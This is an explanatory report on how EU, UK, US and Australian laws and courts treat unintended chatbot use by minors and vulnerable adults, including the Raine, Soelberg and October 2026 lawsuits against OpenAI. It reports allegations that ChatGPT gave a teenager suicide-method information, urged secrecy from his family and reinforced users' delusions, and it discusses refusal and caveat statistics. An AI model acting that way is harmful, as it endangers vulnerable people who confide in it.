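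Anthropic's results suggest that caution need not cause many refusals. Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects with the app's instructions and none without them. With the instructions, it refused 0.45% of harmless requests about suicide and self-harm and none about disordered eating. However, refusal rates don't show whether the answers became vaguer. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is safer than earlier models and also less likely to add unnecessary caveats, so making a model safer does not always conflict with avoiding needless caveats.

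Inferring who is vulnerable leaves most users' answers unchanged, but it requires analysing everyone's conversations to find the few at risk. In the example, only 12 of the 61 people the system flags are recovering from an eating disorder. Leaving numbers out of a meal plan unnecessarily does little harm, but sending a false alert to someone's brother is much worse, which is a good reason to require stronger evidence and human review before sending one.

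Asking users about their vulnerability gives them some control over what they reveal. The evidence from children suggests that an explicit statement helps more than a clue, and Kempermann and colleagues found that people say they would share much of what professionals consider relevant. But someone who is relapsing may deny it, and the answer becomes more health data for the company to protect. A truthful answer may also not be enough, because the advice in Kempermann and colleagues' study remained less safe for highly vulnerable people even after they disclosed five facts.

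The best choice depends on the consequences of a mistake. Giving everyone the safer answer makes sense when it is almost as useful as the riskier one, as with the meal plan. If the user still wants a calorie target, the chatbot can ask about her history then, much as a pharmacist asks about other medicines before selling one. Inferring vulnerability is most valuable in an acute crisis, when the person may not answer a question honestly and an unnecessary helpline number does little harm.

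Isolation is harder to address, because someone who has nobody else to talk to may ask ChatGPT only for recipes and help with forms. No classifier could reliably identify her, and the trial in which people gave up ChatGPT suggests that even practical questions can replace contact with others. It could help a little if the chatbot, by default with every user, avoided presenting itself as a friend and occasionally suggested asking someone they know. But she would soon find that suggestion irritating if it came with every recipe, and she may have nobody to ask.

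## When does the law count a use that nobody intended?

Laws use different tests to decide whether an unintended use counts. The EU's AI Act and medical device law rely mainly on the purpose a company states, so their strictest duties usually don't apply to a general-purpose chatbot used as a friend or therapist. The test in UK law is who is likely to use a service. Under the US children's privacy law, it is mainly whom a service is aimed at and what its operator knows. New laws on companion chatbots apply based on what a product can do or how it behaves, and some of their definitions are broad enough to cover ChatGPT.

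### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The provider's instructions, advertising, public statements and technical documents are the evidence of that purpose. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". The term implies no blame and covers, for example, a widow who talks to a spreadsheet assistant every night because she is lonely.

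These definitions matter mainly because of Article 9 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which requires providers of high-risk systems to assess and reduce the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Providers must also consider whether a system is "likely to have an adverse impact on persons under the age of 18", but they make that judgement in view of the system's intended purpose.

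Under the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if it falls under certain product-safety laws or if its provider intends it for a use the Act lists, such as marking exams or screening job applicants. The list does not include companionship or everyday advice, so ChatGPT does not become high-risk because teenagers confide in it, even if many do and this was predictable. The Act's clearest rule on unintended use applies only to high-risk systems, so it does not cover general-purpose chatbots like ChatGPT, which have the widest range of unintended uses.

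A customer can sometimes change a system's purpose. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI’s intended purpose could define companies’ EU regulatory burden* gives the example of an employer that screens CVs with Copilot after Microsoft has forbidden that use. The employer could then become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. A lawyer quoted in the article calls the rule a potential "massive time bomb" for companies that don't realise this. The rule doesn't help the widow, because companionship is not a listed use, whoever chooses it.

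Article 5(1)(b) is broader because it applies to every AI system. It bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, "with the objective, or the effect, of materially distorting" their behaviour. The distortion must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The effect is enough, so a regulator would not have to prove that the company meant to distort anyone's behaviour.

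Exploitation would still have to be shown. A chatbot that gives a 14-year-old the same sympathetic answer as everyone else hardly exploits his age, but one that makes lonely teenagers feel guilty whenever they try to log off might. Loneliness is not on the list of vulnerabilities, so an isolated adult would have to fit one of the listed categories, for example through a severe mental illness that counts as a disability.

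The duty that certainly applies to most general-purpose chatbots is much lighter. Under Article 50, providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* justifies the duty by citing the risk of impersonation or deceit. Most people who confide in ChatGPT already know it is a machine, so telling them offers little protection against dependence.

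According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that the delay does not cover the duty to tell people they are talking to AI.

| Provision | What it covers | Applies from |
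|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(b), exploiting vulnerabilities | Every AI system | 2 February 2025 |
| Rules for general-purpose models | The models beneath chatbots | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 50(1), telling people they are dealing with AI | Systems that interact directly with people | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 9, foreseeable misuse | High-risk uses on the Act's list | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 9, foreseeable misuse | High-risk systems under product-safety law | 2 August 2028 |

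Until December 2027, then, the AI Act obliges no company to assess foreseeable misuse under Article 9, even for a system that marks exams.

### When a chatbot becomes a medical device

Medical device law also depends on intention. In the US, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks for "objective intent", which it can infer from the company's claims, the product's design and how it is distributed. A chatbot advertised as a treatment for depression is therefore a device, but an assistant offered for drafting and research generally is not, even if thousands of depressed people use it as a therapist.

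A disclaimer alone doesn't determine a product's intended use. If a company's terms said its chatbot was not a therapist but its advertisements showed a customer recovering from depression, the FDA could rely on the advertisements.

Under guidance reissued in January 2026, the FDA does not enforce its device rules against low-risk products intended only for general wellness, such as an app that helps people relax without referring to any illness. In November 2025, it asked an advisory committee of outside experts about generative AI devices for mental health, none of which it had authorised by then. That discussion concerned products that are medical devices, and did not extend that status to general-purpose chatbots because people use them for therapy.

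The UK makes a similar distinction. *Growing up in the online world* (2026), a policy paper from the UK's technology department (DSIT), says the medicines regulator (MHRA) can act on chatbots that "claim to diagnose, treat or manage a mental health condition". The government thinks children need more protection than this. It has promised action on chatbots that give harmful mental health advice, and would consider banning children from some of them if other rules prove insufficient. Such a ban would depend on the advice a chatbot gives, whatever its maker claims.

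There is a good reason to regulate products according to what their makers claim. People also use diaries, novels and search engines as a form of therapy, and few would want those to need a medical licence. But under the same rule, a company can avoid medical regulation by not advertising its chatbot as a therapist, even if it knows that many users treat it as one.

The law could also discourage safeguards, because a chatbot's design is one kind of evidence of intent. A cautious lawyer might worry that assessing a user's suicide risk in detail would count as evidence of medical intent. The worry seems weak for giving a crisis hotline number, which isn't treatment, and stronger for offering a structured course of therapy exercises. Regulators could remove the worry by stating which crisis safeguards they will never count as such evidence.

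### Likely access in the UK

Two sets of UK rules depend on who is likely to use a service. The Children's Code, a statutory code from the data protection regulator, covers online services "likely to be accessed by children", meaning anyone under 18. A company must either establish users' ages with a level of certainty appropriate to the risks or apply the code's protections to all users. These include strong default privacy settings and limits on data collection. The code applies to one-to-one chatbots that handle personal data, but it regulates their use of children's data far more than the answers they give.

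The Online Safety Act requires every service it covers to complete a two-stage children's access assessment. The provider first asks whether children can access the service, and may answer no only if it uses age verification or age estimation that normally keeps them out. A minimum age in the terms of service is not enough. If children can get in, the provider then asks whether a significant number of them use the service, or whether it is of a kind likely to attract them. For existing users, the Act requires evidence about "who actually uses a service" rather than whom the provider intended it for.

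The Act almost certainly counts children's use of a popular chatbot, even if the chatbot is meant for adults. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, found in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) that children were more likely to use chatbots than adults, about two-thirds of whom used them. Anthropic would need evidence that few children use Claude, or checks that normally exclude them, because it could not rely on Claude's minimum age of 18.

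A service that children are likely to use must assess the risks to them, then follow Ofcom's codes of practice or take equally protective measures. Ofcom's online safety director reminded companies of this in August 2026. Griffiths (2026) wrote in *Safety duties remain in force and Ofcom expects full compliance* that the planned new rules for children had not changed companies' existing duties.

However, the Act does not cover every chatbot. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that one falls outside if it meets all three of these conditions:

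- People can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users.
- It does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers.
- It cannot generate pornographic content.

Parliament wrote the law for social media and search engines, so it covers a one-to-one chatbot mainly if the chatbot works like one of them. Two chatbots could give a boy identical advice about fasting, and only the provider of the one that can search the web would have a duty to protect him from it. DSIT says that the law already covers most of the chatbots that are most popular with children. But it is less clear how the duties on search services apply when a chatbot replies without searching, and a child who confides in a chatbot may seldom prompt it to search.

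The UK government has begun to close part of the gap. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, lets ministers bring the remaining chatbots under the Online Safety Act. The government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) states that ministers may use this power only against illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI for certain serious crimes. A newly covered chatbot might therefore have to avoid encouraging suicide, which can be a crime, but still be allowed to give advice that promotes an eating disorder, which may be harmful without being illegal. DCMS opened a seven-week consultation on the extension on 8 December with *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026).

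Other planned rules would apply to children more directly. DSIT intends to require breaks for all chatbot users under 18 and to stop general chatbots from offering children sexual role-play. It has not yet decided how often the breaks should be or exactly which chatbots must provide them.

### What a company knows about a user

The main US privacy law for children, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), gives companies a reason not to investigate whether their users are children. It covers services "directed to children" and services whose operators have "actual knowledge" that they are collecting personal information from a child under 13. Those operators must generally notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting the information.

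Under COPPA, whether a service is directed to children depends on things like its subject matter, language, characters, advertising and audience. A chatbot that drafts contracts and debugs code is unlikely to qualify as a whole, even though millions of American children under 13 have tried one. COPPA's protection then usually depends on whether the company knows that a particular user is under 13.

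COPPA does not require the operator of a general-audience service to investigate its users' ages. If a 12-year-old enters a false birth date and the company believes her, it has no actual knowledge that she is under 13 and no duty to contact her parents. A better age check could give it that knowledge, and it would then have to obtain her parents' consent or delete her data. A company that cares only about its legal duties therefore has a reason to ask for a birth date once and accept the answer.

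OpenAI's age prediction does not solve this problem, although it looks for minors whom the law does not require OpenAI to find. It doesn't separate children under 13 from older teenagers, so OpenAI can't use it to learn whether a user is under 13, which is what matters under COPPA. If OpenAI moves a 12-year-old to the teen version, it still doesn't have her parents' consent.

Chatbots also make it harder to define what a company knows about its users. Suppose a child writes that she is in fourth grade and the chatbot simplifies its explanation of fractions. The software has used this information, but no employee has read it. Counting only what employees know would treat the company as unaware of information its product uses in every reply, but if every passing remark counts, a novelist writing in a child's voice could trigger a request for parental consent.

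A sensible middle course would be to treat a user's age as known once the system stores it or repeatedly relies on it as fact. Common Sense Media's testers gave their age as 13, which shaped ChatGPT's answers but did not change their accounts. This rule would have covered them if they had said they were 11.

Lawmakers have other ways to weaken the incentive. Under California's age-signal law, a developer that receives a child's age band cannot claim it didn't know the user was a child. A 2025 Senate proposal to update COPPA would protect users under 17 and count knowledge "fairly implied" by objective circumstances. Under that standard, a company could not ignore a month of messages about fourth grade just because the account listed the user's age as 22.

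### Companion-chatbot laws

California, the US Senate and Australia have each tried to regulate companion chatbots as a type of product. Each measure's definition of that type determines whether it covers a general-purpose chatbot that somebody uses for companionship.

#### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including through human-like features and the ability to sustain a relationship over several interactions. The definition does not require the company to intend companionship. ChatGPT can hold a warm conversation and remember earlier ones, so it seems to fit.

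The law's exceptions also depend on use. The law excludes a bot "used only for" customer service, a business's operations, productivity and a few similar purposes. Read literally, the law denies this exception to an assistant designed for work if people also talk to it about their divorces. A company could reply that "used" refers to what an operator deploys the bot for, since otherwise one customer seeking companionship could change a product's legal status. The wording allows that reading, which would again make a company's marketing relevant to whether the law applies.

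Lawyers have noticed that the definition is broad. According to Bass, Berry & Sims' *California companion chatbot bill*, a chatbot's purpose does not decide whether it counts as a companion unless an exception applies. VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter give the same warning in the title of their article, *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*.

If SB 243 covers a chatbot, some duties protect users of every age, and the operator doesn't need to know how old they are. The operator must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

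The additional duties towards minors apply only to a user the operator "knows is a minor", which again raises the problem of what the operator knows. The duties are also modest. The operator must tell the minor that the chatbot is AI, take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and encouragement of sexual conduct, and remind the minor at least every three hours to take a break. In the Aura data from monitored phones, even the heaviest user averaged slightly less than three hours a day on AI apps, so few children would see the reminder.

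#### The proposed GUARD Act

Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act would go much further and ban minors from AI companions. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to a statement from his office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The version the committee reported in May, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), significantly changed the definition of a companion.

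The original bill covered a chatbot "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication. The new text covers a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction if it also shows persistent affection, engages in "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user", or presents a lasting persona as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

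The revision narrowed the bill overall, but it dropped the word "designed", so a company could no longer answer that it had built its product for work. Whether the bill covered a chatbot would then depend largely on whether its sympathetic replies counted as "simulating" emotional interaction. Giving a distressed boy a hotline number and encouraging him to speak to his mother probably wouldn't count, but discussing his feelings every evening, remembering them and saying that it is glad he came back probably would.

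The consequences apply to the product, not only to that boy. Its operator would have to freeze existing accounts until their holders proved they were adults, and typing a birth date would not be enough. It would then have to exclude every user identified as a minor. Penalties could reach $250,000 per violation. To avoid this, a company might make its assistant respond coldly to emotional disclosures, which could give a suicidal teenager a worse answer than the one the bill was meant to improve.

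Separate offences cover any chatbot that sexually engages minors or induces them to harm themselves. They require knowledge or "reckless disregard", so a company could not protect itself by ignoring an obvious risk. This standard handles wilful ignorance better than COPPA's test does, but it applies only to extreme conduct.

The bill was still awaiting a Senate vote in late June, when Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that the House had passed its own children's safety package. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* describes a later clash between the House package, which several senators called "toothless", and four Senate committee proposals, some of them about chatbots.

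#### Australia's codes

Australia relies less on deciding whether a chatbot is a companion. eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, says in *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online* that the codes cover "generative AI systems – including companion chatbots". The wording suggests that a general-purpose chatbot can be covered even if its maker never offered it as a companion, though its exact duties depend on how the codes classify the service.

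Companion chatbots have specific rules. eSafety's *Schedule 4 Social Media Services Core Features Online Safety Code* (2026) requires a social media service with a companion feature to assess the risk for each restricted category of AI-generated material. In a statement carried by Medianet (2026), Commissioner Julie Inman Grant said companion chatbots must either prevent material such as sexually explicit content or use age assurance to keep children from it. They must also provide crisis and mental health information. Defying a direction to comply can cost a company up to A$49.5 million.

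These duties concern what a chatbot produces, so a general-purpose chatbot that never wrote anything sexual or encouraged self-harm could comply with them and still become a child's only confidant.

### One 14-year-old, four tests

Suppose a company advertises an AI assistant for emails, reports and spreadsheets, and its terms set a minimum age of 18. A 14-year-old boy opens a free account, claims to be 25, and tells the assistant most nights that he hates school and that nobody likes him. It answers kindly and remembers what he said. The table shows how the law in each place would treat his use.

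| Test | Law | Does his use count? | What he would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | EU AI Act | As foreseeable misuse, but this has no effect unless the assistant is high-risk | A notice that he is talking to AI, unless it is obvious |
| Intended purpose | Medical device law, US and UK | No, if the company makes no medical claims | Nothing |
| Likely access | UK Children's Code | Yes, if children are likely to use the assistant | Protection for his data |
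| Likely access | UK Online Safety Act | Yes, if the Act covers the assistant and enough children use it | Protection from content harmful to children |
| Knowledge | COPPA, US | No, because he is over 12 | Nothing |
| Product type | SB 243, California | Probably | A crisis referral if he expresses suicidal thoughts |
| Product type | GUARD Act, proposed | Possibly | Exclusion, if an age check identifies him |
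| Product type | Australian codes | Probably, for restricted material | Protection from sexual content, and perhaps crisis information |

Small changes that make no difference to the boy can change whether the law counts his use. If the company removed web search, the assistant could fall outside the Online Safety Act. If it started selling the same assistant for ranking job applicants, the EU could treat it as high-risk from December 2027. The company would then have to assess foreseeable misuse, which might make the boy's conversations relevant.

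If the boy were 12, he would be young enough for COPPA, but that may matter less than expected because the company would still believe he was 25. If he told the assistant his real age, he might get SB 243's reminders for minors, provided that telling the software counts as telling the company.

The UK test comes closest to the right approach, because neither a product's marketing nor its minimum age settles the outcome. But the test depends on how many children use the product. The provider of a workplace assistant with only a handful of child users might owe them nothing under the Online Safety Act, however much they relied on it. DSIT's planned breaks could miss these children too, since it intends to exempt chatbots "typically used in business or customer service settings", even when a particular person uses one differently.

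SB 243 protects a single unusual user better. Its crisis duty covers everyone, so it applies even if the boy lied about his age and few others like him use the assistant. The law gives him no protection if he is lonely but not in crisis.

### Objections to broader rules

Critics argue that the broader definitions cover too much. EFF objected that the original GUARD Act could apply to ChatGPT, customer-service bots, research tools and the summaries in search results. It welcomed the narrower text but still finds the new definition unclear in borderline cases. Vague wording matters more when penalties are high, because a company will restrict lawful conversations to avoid any risk of a penalty.

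ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, adds in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) that the bill restricts speech and takes the decision away from parents. Under the bill, a parent could not let a 16-year-old use an empathetic tutor or coach. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and warns that differing rules would complicate compliance without protecting children. She prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

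These arguments are strong against a broad ban but much weaker against a broad duty to respond safely to a crisis. If a definition wrongly includes a research tool, requiring a crisis protocol adds little burden because few of the tool's users will ever need it, whereas freezing every account adds a large one. Lawmakers can therefore use a broad definition for safeguards that impose little burden and a narrow one for bans and identity checks. SB 243 roughly follows this approach, while the GUARD Act attaches its most burdensome duties to an uncertain definition.

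Parental controls, which Ambrose favours, would not have helped the boy. His parents don't know about his account, and the company thinks he is an adult.

Lawmakers can also regulate a feature instead of a type of product. The UK plans to bar under-18s entirely from chatbots that primarily offer sexualised content, while other chatbots would only have to withhold such features from children. The technology secretary calls these features "intimate functionalities", according to CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026). With this approach, nobody has to decide whether ChatGPT counts as a companion. It works better for sexual role-play, which a company can recognise and block, than for emotional support, which can arise in a conversation about homework.

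The other main objection is the loss of privacy. EFF has general concerns about anonymity and data security, and it also argues that many people would rather give up a service than submit to an identity check.

Regulators reply that age assurance must respect privacy. According to eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*, companies must consider whether their checks comply with privacy law and whether the intrusion is proportionate to the safety aim. The GUARD Act would forbid companies to share or sell age-check data or to keep it longer than reasonably necessary, and would let them rely on an age that an app store had already verified. These limits reduce the harm from a leak, but adults who must prove their age still lose their anonymity.

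Part of the conflict disappears if a duty doesn't depend on age. A company doesn't need to know a user's age to show a crisis hotline, or to stop its chatbot from claiming to love users or making them feel guilty for leaving. Age checks are harder to avoid where adults may use a feature that children may not, such as sexual role-play. A law could require proof of age for that feature alone, so that someone who wants help with a spreadsheet or wants to talk about a bad day could use the chatbot without it.

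## What have courts and enforcers said about users who were not supposed to be there?

No court appears to have decided whether a chatbot company is liable for harm to someone who broke its terms of use. OpenAI cites a breach of its terms as a defense in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a case over the suicide of a 16-year-old, but the lawsuit is at an early stage. Nine US states have sued OpenAI, mainly claiming that it misled the public about ChatGPT's safety and collected children's data without proper consent. In the EU, a new liability law requires courts to consider how people, including children, will foreseeably use a product.

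### How a forbidden use can still count

A furniture maker can print "Do not stand on this chair" under the seat, but it knows people stand on chairs to change light bulbs. If the chair collapses under someone standing on it, American product law will often let her sue, because the maker could foresee the use. Ignoring the warning may still reduce her compensation.

In California, where many of the chatbot cases are, strict liability lets an injured person sue the maker of a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. The state's Supreme Court set out two tests for a defective design in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. It is also defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. For this second test, once the claimant shows that the design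 caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the risks don't outweigh the benefits.

The claimant can also sue for negligence, which requires showing that the company owed her reasonable care and failed to provide it. Either way, she must show that the defect or carelessness was a substantial factor in the harm, though it need not be the only one.

The terms of use can affect each part of the case:

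| What the claimant must show | How the terms could matter |
|---|---|
| A defect or a lack of reasonable care | The company can cite them as a warning, and the claimant can reply that it never enforced them |
| A foreseeable use | A ban shows that the company didn't intend the use, but also suggests that it expected it |
| Causation | The company can argue that the forbidden use caused the harm, not the design |
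| Damages | The user's own fault may reduce them |

A ban can count against the company that wrote it. For example, a rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm suggests that OpenAI expected some users to do so.

### What the Raines allege

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, died on 11 April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. The allegations below come from the *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's lawyers at Edelson PC wrote. It quotes extensively from Adam's chats, but no court has tested its account of them.

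Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for subjects such as geometry and chemistry. By late autumn he was telling it about his anxiety and loneliness. His parents allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods, urged him to hide his intentions from his family and offered to draft a suicide note.

They blame OpenAI's product decisions. They allege that in May 2024 the company replaced a rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm with an instruction to stay in the conversation and let users feel heard. In February 2025, it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

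The complaint gives two different dates for the end of the refusal rule, May 2024 and February 2025. If the rule ended in May 2024, before Adam started using ChatGPT regularly, its removal can't explain why his use increased in 2025. A change in February 2025 might explain the increase, but so might his worsening state of mind.

The family relies heavily on Adam's own messages to show that OpenAI knew about the danger. OpenAI's moderation system allegedly flagged 377 of them for self-harm, 23 with more than 90% confidence, but did not end the conversations or alert his parents. Such systems often raise false alarms, so a company could reasonably overlook one flagged message, but overlooking hundreds from the same account is much harder to excuse. As under COPPA, though, it is unclear whether a company "knows" what only its software has recorded.

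The complaint also quotes Sam Altman's remark that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach" and that "we haven't figured that out yet". The remark is weaker evidence than it looks because Altman made it in a July 2025 podcast, three months after Adam's death, and he meant that OpenAI hadn't figured out how to keep such conversations legally confidential.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and blamed any harm partly or wholly on his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted by Futurism. The NBC News report *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* describes this as an argument that the boy misused the chatbot.

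According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, the company relied on three parts of its terms: an age restriction, a ban on using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and a clause that people use it "at your sole risk". The article describes the age restriction as a ban on everyone under 18, but in March 2023 OpenAI's terms already allowed users aged 13 to 17 who had a parent's or guardian's permission. Adam was old enough to use ChatGPT with permission, so the question is whether he had it.

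The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). In their complaint, the Raines argue that OpenAI owed a duty of care to all foreseeable users, including vulnerable minors, and that a reasonable company would have included age verification and parental controls. On this view, Adam's lack of permission counts against OpenAI, because the company let a 16-year-old use ChatGPT without checking.

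Of the five kinds of use in OpenAI's answer, only "unforeseeable use" directly addresses California's test for strict liability. It also seems the hardest to prove, because OpenAI allowed teenagers to use ChatGPT, banned self-harm in its terms and ran software to detect it. Lawyers routinely list every available defence at this stage to avoid losing the right to raise it later, so the list doesn't show which arguments OpenAI thinks are strong.

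The contract may not protect OpenAI much either. California generally lets minors cancel their contracts, and its courts have long been reluctant to let manufacturers use a contract to escape strict liability for consumers' injuries. The parents are also suing for their own loss, and Adam could not sign away their claim by accepting the terms.

OpenAI's argument about causation is more substantial. Claims Journal reports that the company says Adam told ChatGPT he had been having suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. He also wrote that he had asked people around him for help and that they had ignored him.

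These facts, if true, would not end the case, because a product can be a substantial factor in the death of someone who was already at risk. If there were close to 100 referrals, and each was a response to one of the 377 flagged messages, then most of the flagged messages did not lead to a referral. The two numbers come from opposing sides, and only the full chat history could show how the referrals correspond to the flagged messages.

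An older California case could help OpenAI against the negligence claims. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the state's Supreme Court held that church counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to refer a suicidal young man to professional care. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot company owes its users no greater duty. But the Raines allege more than a failure to refer. They say ChatGPT encouraged Adam and helped him plan his suicide.

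### Where the case stands

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court granted a request to coordinate Raine with 11 other cases against OpenAI (*Order Re*, 2026). He paused all 12 until a judge was assigned to manage them. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. Coordination avoids repeating the same evidence and legal arguments in each case, but it can delay a family whose case was further along.

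Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported that there were about two dozen cases by a hearing in July and that lawyers expected 50 or more. The litigation could last for years. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported that the families were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

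### When the user is an adult

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Two lawsuits blame ChatGPT for reinforcing his delusions. First County Bank, the executor of his mother's estate, sued in California state court over her death, and his own estate sued in federal court over his suicide. In a passage quoted by Courthouse News, the bank alleges that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed of Stein-Erik's delusional thinking".

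Soelberg was an adult, so OpenAI can't argue that he was too young or needed a parent's permission. The dispute is about his condition, and whether OpenAI should have expected people with delusions to use ChatGPT and designed it to respond safely. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania makes it easier to argue that the company should have expected such users, but it published the estimate two months after the deaths. To prove what OpenAI knew at the time, the claimants would need earlier internal evidence or Soelberg's conversations.

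The terms of use are an even weaker defense against the claim over the death of Soelberg's mother, because she was not a party to anything he agreed to when he opened his account.

Other adults allege that they told ChatGPT about the beliefs that made them vulnerable. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT and it drove him deeper into them. If his account is accurate, his messages could have revealed the problem, which makes his case stronger than that of someone who asked only ordinary questions.

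### The lawsuits of October 2026

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) recounts 13 complaints filed against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs. OpenAI can still contest the allegations in all of them.

| Suit | Brought by or for | Main allegation about OpenAI and its users |
|---|---|---|
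| Eight state suits | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | Insiders' warnings should have alerted it to the dangers, and it did too little to find out which users were children |
| *Doe* | A mother, her two children and a proposed class of minors | It wrongly acquired children's data |
| *Habib* | The family of a 15-year-old who died by suicide | It let a minor into discussions beyond his maturity |
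| *Hill* and *Works* | Two people who say ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis | It knowingly exposed the public to a product that exploits vulnerable users |

The fifth private suit, brought by James Gates, also alleges harm from OpenAI's products.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. This avoids some of the difficulties in Raine, because consumer protection law usually lets a state act against misleading claims without proving that they injured a particular person. The states may therefore not need to prove what caused any one death.

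OpenAI's terms of use could also work against it in such a case. If a company tells parents that its product excludes children under 13 but does little to keep them out, a state can argue that the statement is misleading. The states make a similar argument about ChatGPT's 12+ and 13+ app-store ratings, which they describe as part of a false appearance of safety. If a court accepted this argument, it would be treating a content rating as a broader promise than Apple does.

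The states' second main claim is that OpenAI collected and used children's data without proper consent and without taking appropriate steps to find out which users were children. This is closer to alleging that OpenAI should have known it had child users than that it did know. The difference matters under laws such as COPPA that can require actual knowledge.

Florida sued OpenAI in June, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT. The state wants civil penalties and an order barring OpenAI from collecting certain data from those children without a parent's consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*. Courts in nine states will now consider many of the same claims and may reach different conclusions.

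The *Doe* case, filed in a federal court in California, is about OpenAI acquiring the data, so the family may not have to show that any conversation harmed the children. Only governments can enforce COPPA directly, so private plaintiffs must rely on other laws. What OpenAI knew about users' ages could still matter if it argues that it reasonably believed it was dealing with adults.

*Habib* differs from *Raine* in two ways, one of which could help the family and the other OpenAI. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the organisations representing the family, Mathias Habib had no history of mental health problems, and a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. OpenAI would therefore find it harder to blame earlier problems. But the family alleges that philosophical conversations convinced him life was suffering, and such conversations may contain few of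 the explicit warning signs that crisis detection looks for. OpenAI could argue that this harm was harder to foresee.

At 15, Mathias was also above OpenAI's minimum age. His father's main complaint is that the company allows children to use ChatGPT at all, and better enforcement of the terms would not have changed that.

### What courts have decided so far

The closest ruling on liability involved a companion chatbot. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's claims against Character.AI's maker proceed, including claims of defective design and failure to warn. The ruling shows that such a case can survive an early challenge, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that the parties settled before the court decided whether the claims were right.

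The *Garcia* ruling left open whether a chatbot is a product. If it is, its maker can face strict liability, but if it is a service, a claimant usually has to prove negligence. In California's coordinated social media cases, the judge dismissed the product liability claims in October 2023 but let the negligence claim continue, as *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024) recounts. The chatbot cases could follow the same path, leaving OpenAI to face negligence claims but not strict liability.

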